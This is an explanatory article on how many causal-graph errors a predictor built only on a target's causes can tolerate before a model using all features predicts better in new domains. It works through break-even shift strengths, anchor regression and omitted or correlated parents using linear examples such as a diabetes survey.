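# How much causal-graph error a causal-feature predictor tolerates before an all-feature model predicts better in new domains

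## Predicting from causes, and the ways a causal graph can be wrong

A causal-feature predictor is a statistical model that predicts a target using only the target's direct causes. For example, a health survey might record whether each respondent has diabetes, along with education, past smoking, blood pressure and other measurements. Education and past smoking affect the risk of developing diabetes, while high blood pressure is often a result of it. A model fitted on education and smoking alone lacks the information in blood pressure, so among people like those in the survey it will normally predict worse than a model fitted on everything. The reason to use it is that it may predict better in other populations. If doctors in another state treat blood pressure earlier, or clinics there measure it differently, the old link between blood pressure and diabetes stops holding, while the effect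 of smoking on diabetes probably stays about the same.

Someone has to decide which features are causes, though, and usually records that decision in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Some graphs leave out true causes, and some have an arrow pointing the wrong way. The *tolerance* is the number of errors a graph can contain before the model built on it predicts worse in a new population than a model that uses every feature. It depends on how much the new population differs from the original one, and on how much less accurate the causal model was than the all-feature model in the original.

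The diabetes example comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The paper compared the two kinds of model on 16 prediction tasks, and the all-feature model did better on every one. Nastl and Hardt sorted the diabetes survey's 25 features by reading medical research. Four were clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Six looked like effects, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke and current health insurance (treatment is expensive, so a diagnosis leads people to get insured). Another thirteen fell between the two groups. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can raise weight. Similarly, a bad diet raises the risk, but a diagnosis gives people a reason to eat better. Anyone who draws a causal graph for this survey has to pick a direction for each of these thirteen features,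 and will probably get some of them wrong.

### Graphs, equations and domains

An arrow from smoking to diabetes makes smoking a *parent* of diabetes and diabetes a *child* of smoking. A variable's *ancestors* are its parents, their parents, and so on. Its *descendants* are its children, their children, and so on. The graphs here have no loops, so no variable is its own ancestor. Features that the target causes are *anti-causal*. A *parent-only model* uses the features that a given graph marks as parents of the target, even if the graph is wrong. An *all-feature model* uses every measured feature.

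Behind the graph sits a set of structural equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its parents plus random noise. A stripped-down version for diabetes, with severity as a number Y, would be:

Y = f(education, smoking) + ε

blood pressure = h(Y, salt intake) + noise

These equations run one way only. A change in smoking changes Y. A drug that lowers blood pressure leaves Y where it was.

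An *intervention* replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix a variable at a constant, called a do-intervention, or only shift the variable or make it noisier. A *domain* is a population or setting with its own data distribution, such as a state, a hospital or a year. The theory models a new domain as the old one after some interventions on the features. In the diabetes task, the domains are groups of respondents by race, and the differences between them only loosely resemble interventions by an experimenter.

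### Why the parents keep their relation to the target

Suppose interventions can change any of the features but not the equation for Y. Then Y is still f(parents) + ε, with the same f and the same distribution of ε. The noise is still independent of the parents, since nothing upstream of Y depends on it. So for any given values of the parents, the distribution of Y is the same in every domain. This is nearly the whole proof that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They trace the idea, under the name "autonomy", to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

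The argument assumes that the predictor uses every direct cause of the target. Peters and colleagues draw a small graph in which, if a direct cause is left out or replaced with an indirect one, the target's distribution given the chosen features may differ across domains.

Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so earlier causes add nothing to a model that already includes the parents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with wine in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*. Location affects a wine's quality only through certain production factors, so a model that has those factors gains nothing from location. Price is an effect of quality and predicts it well, but price also depends on the market where the bottle is sold. A model that uses price therefore depends on the market too, even though the market is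 not in the data, and it predicts poorly for bottles from a different market. Ordinary cross-validation cannot detect this problem because the held-out bottles come from the same market as the rest.

### The worst-case guarantee

The formal argument for predicting from a target's causal parents is a guarantee about the worst case. If an adversary can build the new domain by setting every feature to any value, however large, the model built on the true parents has a lower worst-case squared error than any other predictor. This guarantee does not make a stable relation the best one to predict from in every new domain.

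Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof. Take any rival f that differs from the causal function f_causal at some setting a of the features, and consider the intervention that fixes the features at exactly a. The noise in Y has mean zero and no relation to features that someone has set by hand, so the rival's expected error is

(f_causal(a) − f(a))² + Var(ε).

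The squared term is positive, so the rival's error in that domain exceeds Var(ε), which is the causal model's error in every such domain. Bing and colleagues assume that none of the features are effects of the target, but the argument also holds when some are, because an intervention that sets blood pressure directly also removes its dependence on diabetes. With linear models, the squared term grows without limit as the adversary increases the magnitude of a, so the error of a rival that puts even a small weight on blood pressure is unbounded.

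Other versions vary the set of domains the adversary can choose from. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, allow every distribution in which the target keeps the same relation to a chosen set of features, which need not be its parents. For linear models, *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that interventions suffice if they create unbounded variability in every direction of the feature space. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) takes the converse view and proposes thinking of causal parameters as the solution to a worst-case problem.

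These results concern the largest error over a family of domains, and they hold only if the family satisfies demanding conditions. They do not show which model predicts better in the particular domain encountered, and another model can outperform the causal one if the shifts are bounded.

Every parent of the target Y must be in the data. Zuo and Wang (2026) show in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that if a parent is unmeasured, the relation between Y and its measured parents is an average over the unmeasured one, weighted by its distribution given the measured ones. That distribution can change between domains even when the equation for Y does not, so the supposedly invariant relation can change too.

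The equation for Y must also stay the same. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves that if interventions of unlimited strength act on the target as well as the features, every linear predictor, including the causal one, has infinite worst-case error. The causal model stays robust if the interventions on the target are bounded. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that nobody can test this kind of stability on training data, because it is an assumption about an unseen domain. They also doubt that anyone can say anything nontrivial about unseen domains without an assumption of this type.

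Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the constant error Var(ε) depends on the noise being added to f. If the noise enters in another way, the error can vary with the distribution of the parents even when the relation stays the same. They also note that interventions can push features outside the range of the training data, where a fitted function must extrapolate.

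The remaining condition is that the graph is right, at least about the parents.

### Sorting graph errors by what they do to the features

The only information a parent-only model takes from the graph is the list of the target's parents, so it is useful to sort graph errors by how they affect that list.

| Error in the graph | Effect on the parent-only model | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing edge from a parent to the target | Loses a parent | Accuracy, and possibly stability |
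| Reversed edge between a parent and the target | Loses a parent | Same as a missing edge |
| Reversed edge between the target and a child | Gains an anti-causal feature | Exposure to shifts in that feature |
| Invented edge from an irrelevant variable to the target | Gains a useless feature | A little estimation noise |
| Missing edge from the target to a child | None | None |
| Any error far from the target, between two other features | None | None |

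"Irrelevant" here means that the variable is not a descendant of the target. By the Markov condition, such a feature gets a weight of zero, given enough data and all the true parents. But errors can interact. If a true parent is missing, an irrelevant ancestor may become useful because it carries information about that parent. In the wine example, the market is harmless on its own, but if a reversed edge adds price to the model, the market becomes informative too, because it helps tell whether a high price comes from the wine or the shop.

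Some anti-causal features are safe to use. Kühne and colleagues define a "stable blanket" that consists of the target's parents, the children that interventions affect neither directly nor through other children, and the other parents of those children. They prove that a model built on the stable blanket predicts at least as well as one built on the parents alone in any domain the interventions can produce. A reversed edge that adds a child to the model harms prediction when the shift affects that child, or affects another cause of the child that the model leaves out.

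A graph can also be wrong because it leaves out a variable, and Kühne and colleagues may have met this problem with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and infrared and visible-light sensors along its length. They tried to predict a yes-or-no target constructed from one infrared sensor. The device's makers had published partial information about its causal graph, with a warning that an absent arrow does not rule out an effect. If absent arrows are nevertheless read as absent effects, the resulting simpler graph implies that the sensors are independent of each other once the lamp settings are known. Tests on the training data rejected some of those independencies in most training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background lighting, in which case every arrow in the simpler graph may still be correct. The predictor based on that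 graph, which used only the lamp settings, had a higher error than one that also used two other sensors.

Work on other uses of causal graphs ranks the error types similarly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), on choosing experiments, argues that a reversed edge does the most damage and that an extra input ends up with a weight near zero. This ranking rests on reasoning alone because the planned experiment ran out of computing resources. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), on measuring how much each feature contributes to an outcome, provides some evidence that removing or reversing edges hurts substantially, while adding edges barely matters. In its simulated gene data, errors confined to non-causal genes did no harm.

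### Why the number of wrong edges can mislead

Researchers mostly evaluate graphs by counting wrong edges across the whole graph rather than by checking the target's parents. The standard count is the *structural Hamming distance*, which Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, define as the number of variable pairs whose edge is present in only one of the two graphs or points in opposite directions. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) describes it as the most popular distance. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) still reports it in the main text, but warns that the choice of metric affects which algorithm looks better.

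Peters and Bühlmann use a five-variable example to show that two graphs can be equally far from the truth in Hamming distance but differ in how well they predict the effects of interventions. In the true graph, X1 causes X2, and both of them cause Y1, Y2 and Y3. One faulty graph adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the arrow between X1 and X2, so each has a Hamming distance of 1 from the true graph. When predicting how an intervention on one variable affects another, the added arrow causes no errors, but the reversed arrow can give wrong answers for eight of the twenty ordered pairs. Peters and Bühlmann propose the structural intervention distance, which counts these wrong answers. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, give an extreme example. If the true graph has no edges and the guessed graph has every possible edge, the Hamming distance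 is at its maximum but the causal distance is zero.

The intervention distance is also the wrong measure for a parent-only model, because the same graph, at the same distance from the truth, can harm predictions for one target but not another. If the target is Y3, both faulty graphs correctly list X1 and X2 as its parents, so the eight wrong answers don't affect the model. If the target is X2, the reversed arrow removes its only parent and leaves the model with nothing to predict from.

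One result does carry over. Henckel and colleagues prove that a graph with all the true edges plus some extra ones has a causal distance of zero. Such a graph also cannot list an effect of the target as a parent, because that edge would form a loop with the true ones. With enough data, its parent-only model therefore predicts as well as the one from the true graph. Someone building a graph only for prediction should lean towards too many edges, provided the directions are right.

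A small calculation shows how edge errors turn into errors in the parent list. Take a target with five parents and three children. Suppose that whoever builds the graph misses each of these eight edges with probability 0.10 and reverses it with probability 0.05, independently, and invents none. A parent stays on the list only if its edge escapes both errors, which has probability 0.85. A child stays off the list unless its edge is reversed, so with probability 0.95. The list is exactly right with probability

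0.85⁵ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.38.

An error rate of 15% per edge may sound tolerable, but it gives the wrong parents in about 62% of graphs. Halving both rates raises the chance of a correct list only to 0.63. The Hamming distance barely tracks any of this. If the graph has another 40 edges among features far from the target, with the same error rates, the expected distance rises from 1.2 to 7.2 and the 0.38 does not move. (Independence is a convenience here, since one bad decision by a graph-building algorithm can easily cause others.)

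In this example, about 56% of graphs leave at least one of the target's parents off the list, and about 14% include at least one child. Including a child is harder to notice because it usually raises accuracy on held-out data from the training domain, while leaving out a parent tends to lower it.

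## When a correct graph pays: shift strength against accuracy given up

Graph errors can only reduce the advantage a correct graph would give, and sometimes it would give none. Even a model built on exactly the right parents beats the all-feature model in a new domain only if the shift lowers the all-feature model's accuracy enough to outweigh the accuracy the causal model gives up in the training domain.

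### The break-even condition

Write R_par(0) and R_all(0) for the expected errors of the parent-only and all-feature models in the training domain, and R_par(t) and R_all(t) for their errors in a new domain after a shift of size t. The in-distribution loss is

L = R_par(0) − R_all(0).

Either model may get worse in the new domain. The extra degradation of the all-feature model is

G = [R_all(t) − R_all(0)] − [R_par(t) − R_par(0)].

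Adding up the terms gives R_all(t) − R_par(t) = G − L, so the parent-only model predicts better in the new domain exactly when G > L. This is an identity, so it holds for any error measure, model or shift. Suppose the parent-only model's error rises from 1.0 to 1.1 between the two domains, and the all-feature model's error rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Then L is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and G is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the parent-only model's error in the new domain is lower by 0.1.

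Each bracket in the formula for G is one model's shift gap, measured in error. The parent-only model predicts better in the new domain only if its gap is smaller than the all-feature model's by more than L. A small gap alone is not a reason to choose a model, since one that predicts the same value for everyone has no gap if the target's distribution doesn't change.

Turning this into a shift strength requires knowing how fast the errors grow. Suppose a feature's values all move by t while the target stays where it was. A linear model with weight w on that feature moves its predictions by wt, and its mean squared error rises by w²t². Adding random noise of variance t² to the feature has the same effect. If the errors of the two models grow as g_all·t² and g_parent·t², where each g is a model's sensitivity to the shift, then G = (g_all − g_parent)·t² and the break-even shift is

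t* = √( L / (g_all − g_parent) ).

The formula applies only when g_all > g_parent. Otherwise the all-feature model predicts better at every shift strength. Among graph errors, a missing parent raises L, and an effect mistaken for a cause raises g_parent.

### A baseline model

The following model is a derivation made for the present purpose, not a result from the literature. A target Y has k parents and one child X:

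Y = 0.5·P₁ + … + 0.5·P_k + ε

X = Y + η

The parents are independent, each with variance 1 and a squared coefficient of 0.25, so each contributes 0.25 to the variance of Y. The noise terms ε and η also have variance 1. The new domain adds independent noise of variance δ² to X and changes nothing else. In the diabetes example, the new domain might be a state whose clinics measure blood pressure less carefully.

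With a correct graph and enough data, the parent-only model learns the sum of the parents' contributions, f, and misses only ε. Its error is 1 in every domain. The all-feature model can also subtract f from X, which leaves ε + η. The two noise terms have equal variance, so the best guess for ε is half of that remainder. The model predicts f + ½(X − f), and its error in the training domain is the variance of ½(ε − η), which is 0.5. In the new domain the added noise enters with weight ½, so the error becomes

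R_all = 0.5 + δ²/4.

Here L = 0.5, g_all = ¼ and g_parent = 0, so break-even is at δ² = 2. The variance of the child's noise has then tripled from 1 to 3. If the graph is correct, the number of parents does not affect the break-even point.

At δ² = 4, the all-feature model's error is 1.5, so mistakes in the graph can raise the parent-only model's error by up to 0.5 before it loses its advantage. At δ² = 1, the all-feature model's error is 0.75, which is lower than the parent-only model's error even with a perfect graph.

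One might expect a large in-distribution loss to push break-even further away, but in this model the opposite happens. Let the target's noise have variance σ² and the child's noise τ². The all-feature model then puts weight σ²/(σ² + τ²) on X − f, the in-distribution loss is σ⁴/(σ² + τ²), and break-even comes at δ² = σ² + τ². With σ² = 1:

| Noise in the child, τ² | Weight on the child | In-distribution loss | Break-even δ² |
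|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

The all-feature model gives a precise child a large weight, which makes the model fragile if that child shifts. The accuracy given up in the training domain is therefore a poor guide to the break-even shift without knowing how the all-feature model uses the features that might shift. The comparison changes again if shifts are proportional to the child's existing noise. Breaking even then requires added noise with five times the original noise variance for the precise child and 1.25 times for the imprecise one.

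### Where the shift lands

The size of a shift matters only if the shift hits something that the all-feature model relies on and the parent-only model does not. In the baseline model it is easy to move each variable in turn:

| Change in the new domain | Parent-only error | All-feature error | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset t, or noise of variance t², in the child | 1 | 0.5 + t²/4 | t² = 2 |
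| Offset t in a parent | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| Offset t in the target itself | 1 + t² | 0.5 + t²/4 | None |

A change in a parent passes through the target to the child, so the child remains accurate evidence about the target and the all-feature model keeps its full advantage. An offset in the target itself, such as one from a new, unrecorded cause of diabetes, is worse for the parent-only model because its inputs don't reflect the offset. The child shifts with the target, so the all-feature model's prediction shifts by half the offset.

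When the target shifts too, the child's noise must increase more before the causal-feature predictor does better than the all-feature model. If the target moves by t while the child gains noise of variance δ², the two predict equally well at δ² = 2 + 3t². A unit offset in the target raises this break-even variance from 2 to 5.

Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in a simulation alongside their study of real datasets. The simulated system had a target, a causal feature, an anti-causal feature, a "spurious" feature that was neither, and a confounder (a common cause) for each feature. The mechanisms were either linear, with random weights between −1 and 1, or a neural network with random weights, and all noise was standard normal. The models predicted whether the target was above zero. Nastl and Hardt trained each model on 1,000 samples, then tested it on 1,000 samples from the same system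 after shifting the target, one feature or one confounder by 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. They compared models that used the causal feature, the causal and anti-causal features, or all three features. They used logistic regression for both kinds of mechanism, and also a neural network for the neural-network mechanisms.

Using all features gave the best accuracy in the shifted domain except when only the anti-causal feature shifted. In that case, the causal model became more accurate once the shift was strong. Nastl and Hardt plot this crossover but give no number for it. The plots are examples from randomly drawn mechanisms, so another draw would move the crossover. The result is therefore solid evidence of which kind of shift favours causal features, but it provides little information about how strong that shift must be.

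In the baseline model, the parent-only and all-feature models perform equally well when the child is offset by √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations of its noise. Scoring by accuracy hardly changes this threshold. With five parents, normally distributed variables and no offset, the parent-only model predicts the sign of Y correctly 77% of the time and the all-feature model 84%. Their accuracies become equal at an offset of about 1.44.

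Some shifts do not follow the squared rule. Suppose the child's response to the target changes from X = Y + η in training to X = cY + η in the new domain. With five parents, the parent-only model predicts better if c is below about 0.40 or above about 2.49. Between those values the all-feature model predicts better, and at c = 1.44 its error is 0.39, lower than its 0.5 in the training domain. Here, the stronger link between disease and symptom makes the symptom more useful, even to a model fitted on the weaker link. G is then negative, and no in-distribution loss is small enough for the parent-only model to predict better.

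### Compromises between the two models

Choosing between all the features and only the parents leaves out everything in between. In the baseline model, a predictor can put any weight w on X − f. Its error is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + δ²).

The parent-only model has w = 0 and the all-feature model w = ½. Here is how a weight of ¼ compares with both:

| Added noise δ² | All-feature (w = ½) | Compromise (w = ¼) | Parent-only (w = 0) |
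|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 1 |

The compromise beats both other models when δ² is between about 0.67 and 6, a range that includes the break-even point between those two. If δ² is known, the best weight is 1/(2 + δ²). This weight is never zero, because the child still carries some information about the target however noisy it gets. As the noise grows without bound, the weight approaches zero and the predictor approaches the parent-only model.

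*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) restates a general version of this calculation that has long been known in work on measurement error. If the new domain adds independent noise of limited variance to the features, the linear model that predicts best in the worst case is a ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights. The size of the penalty equals the variance of the noise.

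Ordinary least squares can produce an unintended compromise. If the training data pool several domains in which the child has extra noise with average variance s, its fitted weight falls to 1/(2 + s) and the break-even point rises to δ² = 2 + 2s. In a similar simulation, Zuo and Wang fitted both models on 20 training environments per type of shift, then added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to a feature that stands in for an unmeasured parent. Including that feature improved predictions when the noise was weak but worsened them when it was strong, even though the model had been trained on perturbed data.

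### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues' own method finds a compromise without a causal graph. It requires an *anchor*, a variable A that nothing else in the system affects and that accounts for some of the variation in the training data. The anchor might be the hospital, year or experimental batch that a record comes from. Let r = Y − b·X be the residual of a linear model with weights b on the features X, and let r_A be the part of r that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, r_A is the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses the weights b that minimise

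E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²].

The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second, weighted by γ, measures how much the model's average error varies between hospitals. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between hospitals (partialling out the anchor). As γ goes to infinity, it approaches instrumental-variables regression, which uses only the variation in the features that the anchor produces. That limit gives the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the features and is unrelated to any hidden causes.

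The computation is simple. One multiplies the anchor-predicted part of every variable by √γ, leaves the rest alone and runs ordinary least squares.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, the penalised error equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifted domains. The shifts lie in the directions that the anchor produced in training, and γ limits their squared size. The average residual at a hospital is the model's response to whatever is different about that hospital. Because the model is linear, doubling that difference would double the response and quadruple the squared error, so multiplying the second term by γ is the same as preparing for differences √γ times as large.

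Their worked example has a hidden variable H that affects both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other terms are independent standard normal variables. The causal coefficient of X is 1. In the new domain, a fixed shift t replaces A. The mean squared errors below follow from these equations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the comparison at t = 1.8.

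| Setting | Coefficient | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At t = 1.8, even least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient, and anchor regression with γ = 5 predicts better than both. A high value of X is partly a sign of high H, which raises Y, and the causal coefficient ignores that information. Least squares gives it so much weight that it predicts too high a Y when X is high for another reason. Anchor regression with γ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. It predicts better than both alternatives for shifts between about 1.48 and 3.46. Beyond that, the causal coefficient predicts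 best.

The baseline model fits the same scheme. If the training domains differ by offsets of +1 and −1 in the child, anchor regression puts a weight of 1/(2 + γ) on X − f, and γ = 2 gives the compromise in the earlier table.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of difference that the anchor produced in training. If all the hospitals in the training data measure blood pressure the same way, no value of γ protects against a hospital that measures it differently. Choosing γ also means guessing how much larger future differences will be than past ones.

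In exchange, anchor regression works in some cases where the causal coefficient fails. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable H instead of X. The causal coefficient then has a higher error than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size. The causal coefficient protects against interventions on X, but a change in H also moves the target, much like the target offset in the baseline model.

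### When the causal function has the lowest worst-case error

The best compromise depends on which interventions can occur, and some sets of interventions rule out any compromise. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* examines which sets do so in a model where the target is Y = f(X) + ξ and a hidden variable can affect both the features X and the noise ξ. Some systems in which X includes children of Y also fit this model, because Y's own noise affects both Y and the child and so acts as the hidden variable.

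For any rival predictor h, the expected squared error under an intervention on the features has the two terms from Bing and colleagues' proof, plus a third:

E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))].

The middle term is the causal function's error, so another function can do better only if the last term is negative, which requires the features to carry information about ξ. If an intervention makes the features independent of the hidden variable, the last term is zero and the earlier proof applies. The paper calls such an intervention *confounding-removing* and proves that if the set contains even one, the causal function has the lowest possible worst-case error, however mild the other interventions are.

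An intervention that removes confounding can hurt the all-feature model without looking extreme. In the baseline model with five parents, replacing the child's values with random draws from the same distribution, unrelated to the patient, leaves the child's average and spread unchanged but raises the all-feature model's error from 0.5 to 2.125. Noise added to the child would need a variance of 6.5 to raise the error as much.

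Other interventions are *confounding-preserving*. They keep the hidden variable's influence on the features but change the resulting values, for instance by adding an offset. If the set contains only these interventions, the causal function generally does not have the lowest worst-case error, except in the linear case with unbounded shifts. Much of the practical disagreement about causal predictors is about which of these two descriptions fits the new domain. A hospital that changes its lab equipment probably adds noise or an offset, while one that stops ordering a test and fills in a default value removes the hidden variable's influence on that feature.

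If a rival has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ under any intervention in the set. A predictor that is optimal for one set of interventions has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's on any subset of it, but can do worse than the causal function if the real interventions fall outside that set.

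In the baseline model, misjudging the noise variance does little harm. A compromise tuned to added noise of variance γ beats the parent-only model up to δ² = 2 + 2γ, so it still predicts better when the true variance is twice the expected one. That margin depends on the noise being independent of everything else. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* also constructs a family of interventions that set the feature to a multiple of the hidden variable. The scale of that variable can't be determined from training data. For any coefficient other than the causal one, some data-generating model fits the training data perfectly but makes the coefficient's worst-case error exceed the best achievable worst-case error by an arbitrarily large amount.

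### Choosing with a few labelled cases

A modeller with some labelled data from the new domain can measure which model does better there instead of guessing δ². Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how much data this takes for linear regression. One of their examples is predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. The new population has a different skin tone, which alters the first symptom and may alter the second. Causal knowledge then leaves two candidate models, one using only the causes and one also using the second symptom, and the modeller needs data from the new population to choose between them.

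The number of labelled cases needed to pick the better candidate depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/Δ cases are enough, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, given plenty of training-domain data and a limited change in the distribution of the features. They also prove that no method can reliably pick the better candidate with fewer, even with two candidates and unlimited training-domain data. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may take on the order of 1/Δ² cases. Their procedure needs fewer because it discards candidates in rounds, and it falls back on a model trained only on the new domain if no candidate performs nearly as well.

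In linear causal models, large shifts create large margins between the parent-only and all-feature models. In the baseline model, the margin is |δ²/4 − 0.5|. At δ² = 10 it is 2, and a few labelled cases should be enough to tell which model predicts better. At δ² = 2.4 it is 0.1, and telling them apart takes roughly ten cases with the better procedure and a hundred with the simpler one, ignoring constants. Near break-even, the number of cases needed grows without limit, but choosing the wrong model there barely worsens predictions.

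## Missing causes: parents the graph omits and parents nobody measured

The parent-only model can lack a cause of the target for two reasons. The cause may be in the data but have no arrow to the target in the graph, in which case only the parent-only model lacks it. Or nobody measured the cause, so both models lack it, although the all-feature model can often recover part of its information from other features. In the baseline linear model, four parents missing from the graph raise the break-even point from δ² = 2 to δ² = 6, while four parents missing from the data raise it only to δ² = 3.

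### Parents the graph omits

In the baseline model, each parent contributes 0.25 to the variance of the target, and the shift adds noise of variance δ² to the target's one child. A parent-only model that lacks m of the parents cannot predict their contribution, so its error rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25m. The all-feature model still has every parent, and its error is still 0.5 + δ²/4. The two errors are equal at

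δ² = 2 + m.

The parent-only model's tolerance is therefore δ² − 2 missing parents, the number at which the two models predict equally well. If the shift is δ² = 6, the parent-only model still predicts better with three parents missing and ties with four missing. If δ² = 3, the models tie with only one parent missing.

The same calculation applies outside the baseline model. A correct graph's advantage in the new domain is G − L, so if each omitted parent adds c to the parent-only model's error, that model tolerates (G − L)/c omissions. The calculation also applies to error rates. If a graph omits each of five parents with probability 0.15, it omits 0.75 parents on average, and the average parent-only error equals the all-feature error when δ² = 2.75.

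Counting omitted parents only makes sense if the parents matter equally, which they rarely do. Suppose the five parents still contribute a total of 1.25 to the variance of Y, but in amounts of 0.80, 0.20, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. At δ² = 5, a correct graph has an advantage of 0.75. Omitting the strongest parent loses 0.80, which is more than the whole advantage. Omitting the other four loses only 0.45, so the parent-only model still predicts better. Because one omission can matter more than four others combined, it is safer to state the tolerance as an amount of explained variance than as a number of edges. *Causal Local States* (2026), a paper on forecasting networks of interacting variables, likewise argues that edges differ greatly in how much they affect prediction, and that an algorithm built to recover the true graph is therefore not the best one for choosing predictors.

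### When the omitted parents shift as well

The calculation so far assumes that the omitted parents have the same distribution in the new domain. If the graph leaves out smoking and the new state has more smokers, the parent-only model predicts too little diabetes there. The all-feature model includes smoking, so its predictions adjust.

Suppose each of the m omitted parents rises by t. The target rises by 0.5mt, the parent-only prediction stays where it was, and the squared error grows by 0.25m²t². Break-even moves to δ² = 2 + m + m²t². If the omitted parents instead gain independent noise of variance t², the errors partly cancel and break-even moves to δ² = 2 + m + mt². With t = 1, the break-even values of δ² are:

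| Omitted parents | No shift in them | Noise of variance 1 in each | Each rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 22 |

At δ² = 6, the parent-only model tolerates four omitted parents, but only two if the omitted parents become noisier and one if they all rise together. A new domain that differs from the old one in many ways at once, such as a poorer state with more smoking and less schooling, is probably closer to the last column than the first.

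### Correlated parents

Parents are rarely independent. Suppose two of them, P₁ and P₂, have a correlation of 0.8 and the graph omits P₂. A regression on P₁ alone gives it a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, because P₁ now also predicts most of what P₂ contributes. The part of P₂ that P₁ cannot predict has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the omission adds only 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 to the error in the training domain, compared with 0.25 if the two parents were independent.

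The inflated coefficient adds error when P₁ moves and P₂ does not. If the mean of P₁ rises by d, the target rises by 0.5d but the prediction rises by 0.9d, and the excess of 0.4d adds 0.16d² to the error. Break-even is then at δ² = 2.36 + 0.64d². At d = 2 that is 4.92, whereas omitting an independent parent would leave it at 3 however far P₁ moved. Once P₁ has moved by more than one standard deviation, omitting the correlated parent adds more error than omitting an independent one, although it added less in the training domain.

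Other changes in the two parents have very different costs:

| Change in the new domain | Error added by omitting P₂ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| P₁ rises by d | 0.09 + 0.16d² |
| P₂ rises by d | 0.09 + 0.25d² |
| Both rise by d | 0.09 + 0.01d² |
| Their correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 | 0.41 |

In the last row, neither parent's average or spread changes, so a modeller who compares the two datasets one column at a time would find no difference.

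Whether P₂ moves with P₁ depends on why they are correlated. If P₁ causes P₂, raising P₁ by d raises P₂ by 0.8d and the target by 0.5d + 0.4d = 0.9d, as the model predicts. The coefficient of 0.9 is then the full causal effect of P₁, and omitting P₂ adds at most 0.09 to the mean squared error under such a shift. If P₂ causes P₁, or a third variable causes both, a shift that acts on P₁ doesn't change P₂, and the error increases by the full 0.16d². *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) draws the same distinction for parents missing from the data, calling them "hidden mediator" and "hidden confounder".

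Economists call the extra 0.4 in the coefficient omitted variable bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a wide range of causal quantities, a judgement about how much the omitted variables could explain is enough to bound the bias, even for flexible machine-learning models. In the linear example, someone who believes that the missing parent, P₂, has a coefficient of at most 0.5 and a correlation with P₁ of at most 0.8 can cap the damage from a shift in P₁ at 0.16d² without measuring P₂.

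The standard correction for a change in the features, giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new domain, does not help here. The training cases with a high P₁ mostly have a high P₂ too, so a regression on the reweighted cases still gives 0.9. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general problem that both the weights and the fitted model can be biased when relevant variables are missing.

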